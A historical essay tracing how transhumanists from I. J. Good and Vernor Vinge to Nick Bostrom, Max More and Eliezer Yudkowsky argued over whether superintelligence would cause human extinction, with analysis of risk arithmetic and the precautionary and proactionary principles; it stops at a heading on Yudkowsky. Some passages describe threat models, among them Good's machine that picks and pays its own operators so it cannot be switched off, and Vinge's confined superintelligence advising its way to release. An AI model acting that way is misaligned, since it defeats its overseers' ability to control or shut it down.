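# Transhumanists and the claim that superintelligence would be an extinction-level event

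## The terms of the dispute, and how transhumanists spoke of superintelligence before 2000

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human body and mind. It became a movement in California during the 1980s. Transhumanists have been interested in gene therapy, mood-altering drugs, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and machines more intelligent than people. Many have hoped for such machines, and some of the same people were the first to argue at length that the machines could kill every human being. Others in the movement think that argument is wrong or badly put. The dispute is often about the sentence "AGI is an extinction-level event", and much of the disagreement comes from people using its words in different senses.

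Transhumanists have never agreed on a single definition of their view. In April 1998, on an internet mailing list where many of them met, one subscriber proposed that the movement needed only one principle, to transcend every boundary that defines "human". Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, objected in *Re: Transhumanist Principles* (Sandberg 1998) that this would let in Scientologists and Gnostics. He defined transhumanism as the idea that people can improve the human condition beyond its current stage "through rational means in a life affirming way". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, took up the question the next day in *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom 1998). He used to tell people that we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limits. He now predicted instead that technology will dramatically transform the human condition,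 and judged it good to use rational methods to overcome those limits. Neither man required the resulting beings to still be human. Transhumanists use the word "posthumans" for descendants or creations of humanity whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

### What the sentence can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. A superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field; *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom 1998) includes scientific creativity, practical wisdom and social skills among these fields. The sentence about extinction refers to AGI, but the danger people argue over comes mostly from superintelligence. Anyone who uses the sentence therefore assumes that AGI will lead to superintelligence fairly soon.

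Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for the risk of any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) repeats this definition. It covers more than extinction, since a permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify with billions of people still alive. Read literally, it might also exclude a case in which humans died out and intelligent machines flourished, because machines built on Earth would themselves be Earth-originating intelligent life.

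An extinction-level event is one severe enough to end a species. The term refers to severity, not probability. A large enough asteroid strike would be an extinction-level event for humanity even if no such asteroid ever came near the Earth. People can therefore use the term to make at least three claims of very different strength.

- Possible extinction: "A superintelligent machine could kill everyone, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out."
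- Default extinction: "A superintelligent machine will kill everyone unless its makers first find a way to prevent it."
- Certain extinction: "Whoever builds a superintelligent machine will kill everyone, no matter what precautions they take."

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and someone who puts it at 99% can both accept the claim if it means only that extinction is possible, but they will want different things done. Possible extinction is a reason for research and caution, which must be weighed against other considerations, such as the diseases the machine might cure. If extinction is the default outcome, builders would have to solve the problem of control before going ahead. If extinction is certain, control is impossible and the only remedy is not to build the machine.

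Whether the claim is true depends on how machines would behave and what their makers can do about it. Whether stating it helps is a separate question that depends on the audience, since listeners can laugh or despair at a true warning, and an exaggerated one can move a parliament to act. Only people who promote the technology must also reconcile the warning with their support for it. An engineer can advocate nuclear power while warning of meltdowns, but he could hardly do so if he believed that every reactor must melt down. Similarly, a transhumanist who hopes for superintelligence can consistently say that it might cause extinction, or would by default, as long as he thinks the danger is avoidable.

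The word "extinction" covers outcomes that transhumanists judge very differently. Suppose that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive in the year 3000. A machine may have killed everyone and then stopped working, or gone on with some task that no conscious being will ever enjoy, so that humanity left nothing behind. Humanity may instead have died out and machines taken its place, with thoughts, projects and perhaps feelings of their own. Or people may have chosen to alter themselves over generations, until a biologist would no longer class them as the same species as their ancestors. A biologist could record an extinction in all three cases. Most people would call the first a catastrophe, whereas the third is close to what transhumanists have worked for. Transhumanists disagree about the second, and the people now called successionists hold that it would be acceptable or even good if the successors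 were worthy. A speaker who warns of "extinction" without saying which case he means can alarm an audience with one while privately looking forward to another.

### Good, Moravec and Vinge

These ambiguities are older than the movement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) described machines that design better machines until an "explosion" occurs and people hand all problems of science and technology over to them. He wrote that the result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

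Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good set out the argument that transhumanists have quoted ever since. Few of them quote the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

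Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is strange because it relies on the machine itself for advice on how to restrain it, and a machine that was not docile would have no reason to give that advice honestly. Bostrom's history of the movement quotes the passage but stops just before the condition, so the argument reads as a promise.

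Good kept writing about the danger, and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), included his later remarks in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of early ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe. In a 1970 paper, Good explained why nobody should count on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He wanted an association to consider the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In the same paper Good, one of the earliest writers to describe extinction by machine, imagined that people became redundant and finally extinct while a complex society of machines carried on. If the machines were not conscious, he wrote, this would be a pointless "zombie world", with a value of zero.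 He still thought it would be preferable to many past human societies, which he believed had negative value because most people lived in misery and a few in luxury.

The roboticist Hans Moravec regarded intelligent machines as offspring, and titled his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a passage reproduced by lukeprog, he writes that these machines "threaten our existence", because even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. He argued that we nevertheless have very little choice but to rush to build them "if our culture is to remain viable". Sooner or later, he wrote, an unstoppable virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit, or the sun will expand. A larger, more varied and more competent culture is better at detecting and surviving such events, and larger events happen more rarely. He concluded that a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite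 chance of surviving forever".

The last step is a mathematical argument stated in ordinary words. If a culture runs a risk *p*<sub>t</sub> of destruction in each century *t*, and the risks are independent, its chance of lasting through all of them is the product (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)… With a constant risk, however small, the product falls to zero and the culture is certain to die eventually. If growth makes the risks shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite, and destruction is not certain in any single century, the product stays above zero. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the surviving culture will include any people, because Moravec defends "our culture", which machines could carry on alone. The argument also leaves out how much risk the machines add in the century in which people build them, which is the number that later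 disputes are about.

Good in 1965 and Moravec in 1988 both used the survival of humanity, or of what humanity had made, as a reason for building superhuman machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, instead emphasized the threat to humanity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), written for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, predicted that within thirty years we would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". Vinge called this event the Singularity, meaning a point beyond which existing models of the world no longer apply, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered four ways it might happen: computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent, networks that wake up together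 with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

Vinge remarked that Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A superintelligent machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He doubted that anyone could stop the runaway, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that such a machine could be confined. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made nanotechnology famous, agreed that superhuman intelligences would threaten the human status quo, but believed that rules or physical barriers would let people use them safely. Vinge replied that a person locked in a house by masters who think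 a million times more slowly could surely, over some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to release. He also argued that building in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous model.

Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction "one possibility" and perhaps not the most frightening. He pointed to how people treat animals, and imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components inside larger ones, some of them doing nothing but signal processing. He was close to certain that the human era would end if superhuman intelligence was feasible, but he allowed that it might not be feasible, since some estimates put the hardware of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. He presented extinction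 only as a possibility, so taking "the end of the human era" to mean extinction overstates his confidence in it.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, in which people use machines to raise their own intelligence, would be a safer route, but he ended up unsure. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and a creature built from scratch might turn out more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Still, the best outcome he could think of was for humans to become their own successors, with kind treatment for those who preferred to stay as they were. Even that troubled him, because a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it used to be once it had grown great enough. The future he described fitted many of "our happiest dreams" but also looked a lot like his own worst case. He concluded that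 the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

### The Extropians and their optimism

While Vinge was writing, a group in California was setting up the first transhumanist organisation. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) shortened this to a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Both definitions list intelligence first, and neither gives humans a special place, so a planet of brilliant machines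 could score very highly on either. However, More also wrote in 1998 that transhumanists, like humanists, favour values centred on our own well-being.

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* says the institute's mailing list was perhaps more important than its conferences. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson were among the more thoughtful regulars, though the same history says the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly". It is hard to establish what subscribers told each other about dangerous machines in the early years. The list began in 1991, and according to lukeprog its members had agreed to keep the early discussions private. A commenter on his timeline found that the surviving archive goes back to 1996. Accounts of Extropian opinion before then therefore rest mainly on what the Extropians chose to publish,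 which probably shows more of their hopes than their doubts.

In the mid-1990s the Extropians had five published principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order, with initials that spell BEST DO IT SO. *Principles Of Extropy*, an outline of the successive versions, records that the principle on optimism called for "rational, action-based optimism, shunning both blind faith and stagnant pessimism". When More drafted version 3.0 in September 1998, list member Dan Fabulich complained that he constantly had to explain the word "dynamic" and suggested "critical" instead. More (1998), in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, replied that "dynamic" was the opposite of "passive", and that he didn't want anyone to think of a "sit-back-and-wait kind of optimism". He later renamed the principle Practical Optimism. More (2000), in *Re: v2.5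 vs v3.0*, explained that the stress was on doing "rather than hoping and wishing". In the same message he defended replacing Boundless Expansion with Perpetual Progress, because the old name had made many people think of paving over the universe.

Extropian optimism was thus a rule about effort, and an Extropian could acknowledge a danger without breaking it. Members who warned that superintelligence might go wrong were still being practically optimistic if they proposed a remedy, but anyone who said that it would certainly kill everybody and that nothing would help would have sounded to the rest like the stagnant pessimists they were meant to shun.

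### The Transhumanist Declaration

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to be more respectable to academics than the Extropians, who were libertarian and whom some critics thought cultish. The association needed a short statement of its members' shared views, and on 27 March Bostrom (1998) sent the mailing list a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*. Two days later Tom Morrow, posting as T0Morrow (1998), pointed out in *Re: Transhumanist Principles 2.1* that the first paragraph merely made a prediction, and that "declaration" might be a better name than "principles". By 8 April the draft had become the Transhumanist Declaration, in a version that Bostrom told the list would "have to do for now".

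The association modified *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) in 2002, and its board, under the new name Humanity+, adopted the present eight points in March 2009. Humanity+ credits the original to twenty-two people, and the current text still appears under their names. The March 1998 draft and the 2009 text differ a good deal on risk.

| | Draft of March 1998 | Text of March 2009 |
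|---|---|---|
| What could be lost | "intelligent life" could go extinct | "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable" |
| Where the danger lies | "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies" | "especially" in "the misuse of new technologies" |
| Dangers of too much caution | "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" would be tragic; openness works better than bans | no such warning |
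| What to do | study the consequences; create forums and a social order for responsible decisions | the same, and reduce existential risks as an urgent, heavily funded priority |
| Artificial minds | their limits are among the things technology could redesign | their well-being counts, with that of humans and animals |

The 1998 draft listed two possible tragedies, the loss of technology's benefits and then extinction. This order is a minor detail, but it fits the rest of the draft, which separately argues against trying to ban technology. The 2009 version dropped the polemic against prohibition and put reducing existential risk first in its list of urgent priorities, ahead of preserving life and health. It also added the statement that "not all change is progress" and a duty towards future generations. The movement's official priorities had thus moved a long way towards caution.

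The descriptions of the danger became vaguer over the same years. The word "extinct" appears in the 1998 draft but not in the 2009 text, which uses "existential risks" instead. Even the draft referred to the extinction of "intelligent life", which leaves open whether it would be tragic for humans to die out and leave intelligent machines behind. Neither text lists superintelligence among the dangers, though a "disaster" could include a machine that pursues its own ends. "Misuse" suggests a person doing harm with a tool, and Vinge had argued that a superhuman machine would not be a tool. The omission may not mean much, since a declaration that many people have to agree on will avoid whatever divides them, and according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* transhumanists were still divided over whether AI would ever bring very sudden change.

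An essay by a single author is better evidence of which dangers a transhumanist of the time had in mind. In *What is Transhumanism?* Bostrom listed ten prospects that readers would soon hear discussed, starting with superintelligent machines. He defined them and noted that several commentators expected them to be feasible within a few decades, but gave no warning about them. "Extinction of intelligent life" is the seventh entry, between longer lifespans and the internet. In that entry he called the risks "as enormous as the potential benefits" and went through nuclear, chemical and biological disasters. His example of a new kind of threat was a terrorist group with nanotechnology, the technique of building things atom by atom that Drexler had described in 1986. He added that there might be other risks nobody had yet imagined. The surviving version of the essay includes slight revisions he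 made in 2001, and he still used nanotechnology as the example in the postscript he wrote that September.

Yet Good had written of human extermination by 1959, and Vinge had explained in 1993 why neither laws nor physical confinement would control a superhuman machine. Anyone on the Extropian list in 1999 could have known these arguments. But most of those whose writings survive saw superintelligence mainly as something to hope for and treated its known dangers as secondary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would later argue that it would kill everyone by default, was then impatient for somebody to build it. Also in 1999, Moravec's *Robot* and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, brought the idea of machines that surpass their makers to a much wider public.

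## 2000 to 2004: extinction risk becomes a transhumanist subject

Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was outside the transhumanist movement, but his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* brought the idea of human extinction by machines to a mass readership. Joy (2000), writing in *Wired* that April, traced his alarm to a hotel bar in autumn 1998, where Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He was most troubled by a passage predicting that people would come to depend on machines' decisions until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". He found on the next page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

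Joy found support for Kaczynski's reasoning in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec recalled that after a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals took only a few thousand years to displace almost all the southern marsupials. He thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Taxes and laws might prevent this, perhaps for a long while. Joy took Moravec to mean that robots would eventually succeed us.

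Joy's own argument was about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine could copy itself many times and get out of control. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require only knowledge, so a small group could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. Most of the developers were companies, and he saw no profit for them in publicising the danger. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot. He thought it would then be a small step to a robot species.

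Joy asked whether we shouldn't proceed with great caution if extinction was "a likely, or even possible, outcome". He did not say that it was certain, or even the default. He took his odds from other people. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for an almost 50% chance of failure. Joy gave no period for Leslie's figure. According to Bostrom (2009), it covers the next five centuries, so it is less alarming than it looks in the essay.

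Joy also objected to the future that Kurzweil hoped for. He thought that if people copied their minds into machines, the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand, and "our humanity may well be lost". A transhumanist could share Joy's fear that machines would displace people without accepting that becoming a machine would be a loss.

He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the knowledge behind them. He considered defensive shields, such as Drexler's proposed artificial immune system for the biosphere, but feared that such a shield might itself attack the biosphere. As a precedent for relinquishment, he cited the United States, which had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons, and the international conventions that followed. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to verify in commercial fields, because inspectors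 would need unprecedented access, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He named three broad fields but did not clearly specify which work within each should stop and which could continue.

### Kurzweil's reply

Transhumanists answered Joy quickly. In May, Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on the subject. Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000), published that October, was more conciliatory. Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He said that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible.

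One of his reasons was that it could not be done. Nanotechnology, for example, came from a general trend towards smaller devices, which many separate projects were pursuing for different purposes. If governments banned a field, he argued, the work would continue underground, without ethics or regulation, and the least responsible people would be the only experts. He also argued that people would die because of a ban. He asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were being cancelled because somebody might one day misuse the same techniques.

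The argument about cancer works against a ban on biotechnology, but Joy had not quite proposed one. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. But he called for relinquishment without specifying what should be relinquished, which invited critics to assume the worst. Kurzweil accepted relinquishment that was "fine-grained". He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, under which engineers would forgo devices able to replicate in the natural environment. He also supported a design in which every device has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He and Joy could agree when the knowledge in question was specific enough, and in 2005 they wrote a joint editorial against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

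Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that society could cope. People had expected viruses to wreck computer networks, yet defences had evolved, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He conceded that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but argued that this strengthened his case, since society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. However, programmers learned to stop viruses through repeated attacks, and nobody could learn that way from a replicator that destroyed the biosphere. His safeguards also do little to address the risk from robots. Denying a nanomachine its copying instructions may stop it from spreading, but a machine cleverer than its makers might obtain the instructions, or do harm without copying itself.

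### Bostrom's four ways to lose the future

Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. The paper was published in March 2002 in a journal formerly called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and in it Bostrom thanks Joy, among others, for discussions. *Existential Risks* first classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and the paper divides them into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

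- Bangs: intelligent life that began on Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: human life continues, but something permanently prevents humanity from becoming posthuman.
- Shrieks: some form of posthuman civilisation arises, but it realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually evolves until the things we value have vanished or almost vanished.

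Bostrom lists eleven bangs in rough order of probability, and stresses that the ranking is meant to start a discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. An engineered virus is fifth and an asteroid tenth. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person in the process. Its makers have given it the wrong goal and enough power to achieve it. Joy had worried about robots that multiply and compete with us, but this machine would be dangerous without doing either. Bostrom considers an ordinary war between people and robots of about human ability extremely improbable, and suspects that films have made it seem more likely than it is.

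Bostrom defined a bang as ending all intelligent life from Earth, yet in his example a superintelligence survives. He evidently did not think its survival made up for the loss. He also listed flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, in which it takes over and imposes its faulty goals on the posthuman world. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could do much the same with its own narrow values. One of the whimpers he feared was that machine minds and people copied into computers would reproduce so fast that those who spent anything on play or art would lose out to those who spent everything on growth. Preventing this might require a single authority over the whole civilisation, and he suggested that a friendly superintelligence could be one.

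Nick Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and set no date by which the disaster would have happened. The figure covers all four of his classes of existential disaster, including disasters in which nobody dies, and he gave no separate number for superintelligence. It is therefore wrong to quote it as an early transhumanist estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

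### Warning without giving up the goal

Under Bostrom's definition, failing to become posthuman is a disaster in the same category as extinction. A civilisation that gave up technology would have suffered a crunch, so he wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks "would therefore be nil". A transhumanist who accepted this could consistently say that technology was the greatest danger humanity faced and that humanity had to keep developing it. The argument depends on what counts as humanity's potential. Someone content for people to live much as they do now for another million years would not call that outcome a disaster, and would have no reason to accept the risks of avoiding it.

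Bostrom agreed with Kurzweil that no ban would be completely effective. He noted that a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough even if it is sometimes broken, but a single breach of a ban on destructive replicators could wipe out humanity. He went further than Joy on enforcement. He thought that if all attempts to persuade a country to accept controls on dangerous nanotechnology failed, other countries should be ready to use force against it, even before it had attacked anyone.

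His more lasting proposal was differential technological development. Even if nobody can stop a technology for good, people may be able to influence how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. They should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this means developing vaccines and sensors sooner and delaying weapons for as long as possible.

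Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies he wanted developed sooner. He argued that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could advise us on policy and shorten the period in which people could build destructive replicators but not stop them. He also argued that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

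To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 20% risk of human extinction, and that a superintelligence, once safely running, would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers used the extra years to learn how to control it, and so cut its risk to 5%, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would also be 76%, and any further progress would make waiting the better choice. In 2002 Bostrom treated the danger as something to survive, and did not consider how much a delay might reduce it.

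*Existential Risks* gave transhumanists a way to discuss extinction without sounding like opponents of transhumanism. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", and mentioned the extinction of intelligent life as an extreme possibility. The *Transhumanist FAQ* came to include a question about whether the technologies it described could cause our extinction, followed by one about whether they should be banned.

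### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

If extinction and delay are both losses, one has to know how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) first estimates how many possible lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. Bostrom took the supercluster to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He supposed that, with technology others had already outlined, each star could power about 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second. A human brain needs at most about 10<sup>17</sup>, so the supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives. For readers who doubted that a simulation could be a person, he also counted only biological humans, at ten billion per star. By that count,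 each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential disaster matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to delay space settlement by more than decades. Such a delay would lose a small part of the future, whereas an existential disaster would lose all or nearly all of it. Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a ten-million-year delay loses one per cent of it, which is about the expected loss from one percentage point of existential risk.

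Let *T* be the length of the usable future, *d* the delay and *p* the chance of success without the delay, and suppose that every year of the successful future is equally valuable. If waiting raises the chance of success by *g*, it is worthwhile when (*p* + *g*)(*T* − *d*) is greater than *pT*, that is, when *g* is greater than *pd*/(*T* − *d*). For a billion years and a delay of ten million, this threshold is *p*/99, so with an 80% chance of success without the delay, a gain of 0.81 percentage points would be enough. If the future is longer, the threshold is even lower.

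The result rests on the impersonal view, which counts all value in the future, including the lives of people who do not yet exist. It also assumes that value adds up across people and that good things in the distant future count as much as good things now, or nearly so. The last assumption matters a great deal because, if each year's good were valued at 1% less than the year before, a delay of only ten years would reduce the total by more than 9%. Most utilitarians reject such discounting for moral purposes, but many people who are not utilitarians care more about the living than about possible people a million years from now. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival*, identifies this population ethics as one of the foundations of Bostrom's case and argues that its premises are invalid.

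Someone who accepts those premises still has no reason to favour giving up advanced technology for good, because that would lose nearly the whole future. The argument permits a very long pause, provided it ends. Later writers have blurred this distinction between delay and permanent loss. EA Forum's *astronomical waste* notes that they commonly use the phrase for the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

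In the same paper Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only because of what it does to particular people. If nobody now alive will live to enjoy the settled universe, then extinction would take an average of perhaps forty years from each of some six billion people. He judged this loss comparable in scale to the ongoing tragedies of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

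The conclusion changes if some people now alive might live for an enormously long time. Bostrom thought that nobody should be confident enough about the future to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. If extra years and greater mental powers never stop being valuable, even a 1% chance of such a life is worth a great deal. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who holds the person-affecting view must therefore weigh the risk of catastrophe against the deaths that would occur during a delay. Bostrom did not carry out this calculation in detail until 2026, but he had already noted in *Existential Risks* that about 150,000 people died every day, and that on such a view their deaths were part of an "ongoing, potentially existential, disaster".

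### The proactionary principle

The Extropians gave more weight to the harm done by waiting. In February 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online conference, the Vital Progress Summit, to challenge the precautionary principle. Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey were among the keynote participants. A well-known 1998 version of the principle calls for precautions against threats of harm even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), More objected that people who apply this rule imagine the worst about a new technology and assume that refusing it does no harm. He argued that a strict version would have stopped chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. A notice also titled *The Proactionary Principle*, on the life-extension website Fight Aging!, welcomed his alternative,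 arguing that relinquishment leads to "millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging".

More's first draft had seven clauses. He wrote them with chemicals, pesticides and modified crops in mind and did not mention AI, which he discussed at length in essays from 2023 onward. One can still apply each clause to a proposal to delay AGI by ten years.

| | What More required | Applied to a ten-year delay of AGI |
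|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value the freedom to innovate; those who want a restriction must prove their case | Supporters of the delay must show that it is needed |
| 2 | Judge risk by available science, not popular perception, and allow for common biases | Films about robots count for nothing; in 2004 there was also no superintelligence to study |
| 3 | Put known and proven threats to health and environment before hypothetical ones | Disease and ageing come before extinction by machine |
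| 4 | Treat technological and natural risks alike, and count the benefits in full | A death from old age counts as much as a death caused by a machine |
| 5 | Estimate what is lost by abandoning a technology, and the costs and risks of substitutes | Add up the cures that come ten years late, and ask what people would build instead |
| 6 | Restrict only if harm is both significantly probable and severe; allow for adaptation; keep the restriction proportionate | Extinction is severe and nobody adapts to it, so everything depends on its probability |
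| 7 | Rank human and other intelligent life above other species, non-lethal threats to health above purely environmental ones, immediate threats above distant ones, more certain above less certain, irreversible above transient | Distance and uncertainty count against the delay; the permanence of extinction counts for it |

The third clause comes closest to ruling out the delay, because every threat of extinction by a new machine is hypothetical until it happens. The seventh, however, gives priority to irreversible harm, but does not specify what to do when the irreversible threat is also the uncertain one. More said that the chosen measure should have the highest expectation value, meaning probability multiplied by magnitude. Someone applying his rule this way could approve the delay for Bostrom's reasons if they counted future generations in the magnitude. The phrase "human and other intelligent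 life" would even let them count machines among those at risk.

More's later version of *The Proactionary Principle* added a clause, "Renew and Refresh", under which decision makers set a point for revisiting their decision. A fixed-length delay fits this clause better than Joy's open-ended relinquishment does. More and Bostrom still differed on how people learn. More held that being proactive includes "learning by acting", whereas Bostrom had used "proactive" two years earlier to mean foresight and preventive action against dangers that allow no learning from mistakes. An essay carried by the Lifeboat Foundation later criticized Bostrom's idea of existential risk as "precautionary rather than proactionary" and "rather un-transhumanist in spirit".

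### Ten years under each rule

On the impersonal view of "Astronomical Waste", a ten-year delay to superintelligence matters very little if the future lasts a billion years. The delay is worthwhile if it raises humanity's overall chance of success by more than about one part in a hundred million. It would not be worthwhile if it made AI safer by five percentage points but left the world six points more exposed to engineered plagues or nanotechnology. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, so he would probably have opposed the delay, even though he was about to publish the best-known argument that delays matter very little.

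On the person-affecting view, a delay would have to improve the odds of success by much more to be justified. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 550 million people die in ten years, roughly 9% of the six billion Bostrom counted. Suppose a successful AGI would promptly end death from disease and ageing, and the chance of success without a delay is 80%. Ten years of waiting would have to raise that chance to about 88% for as many people now living to survive. A smaller increase would be enough if the AGI would save only some of the dying, or save them only decades after its arrival.

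More's rule can be applied without any of these numbers, because he asked for proof before weighing the costs of a restriction against its benefits. In a note to *Existential Risks* about the precautionary principle, Bostrom had remarked that rules about who bears the burden of proof can easily become "unreasonably simplistic". His remark also applies to More's rule, which puts the burden on the other side. If nobody knows whether a machine would kill everyone, the precautionary principle forbids building it and the proactionary principle forbids stopping it. More's sixth clause did at least specify that a supporter of delay would have to show a significant probability of severe harm. By 2004 Bostrom had described how a superintelligence with the wrong goal could kill everyone, but he had not yet argued that it probably would.

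## 2001 to 2012: the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, turned examples like Bostrom's into a general argument that extinction was the default outcome of building a superintelligence. In 2000, aged twenty, he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but within three years he had concluded that his own early designs would have been fatal if they had worked.

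### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

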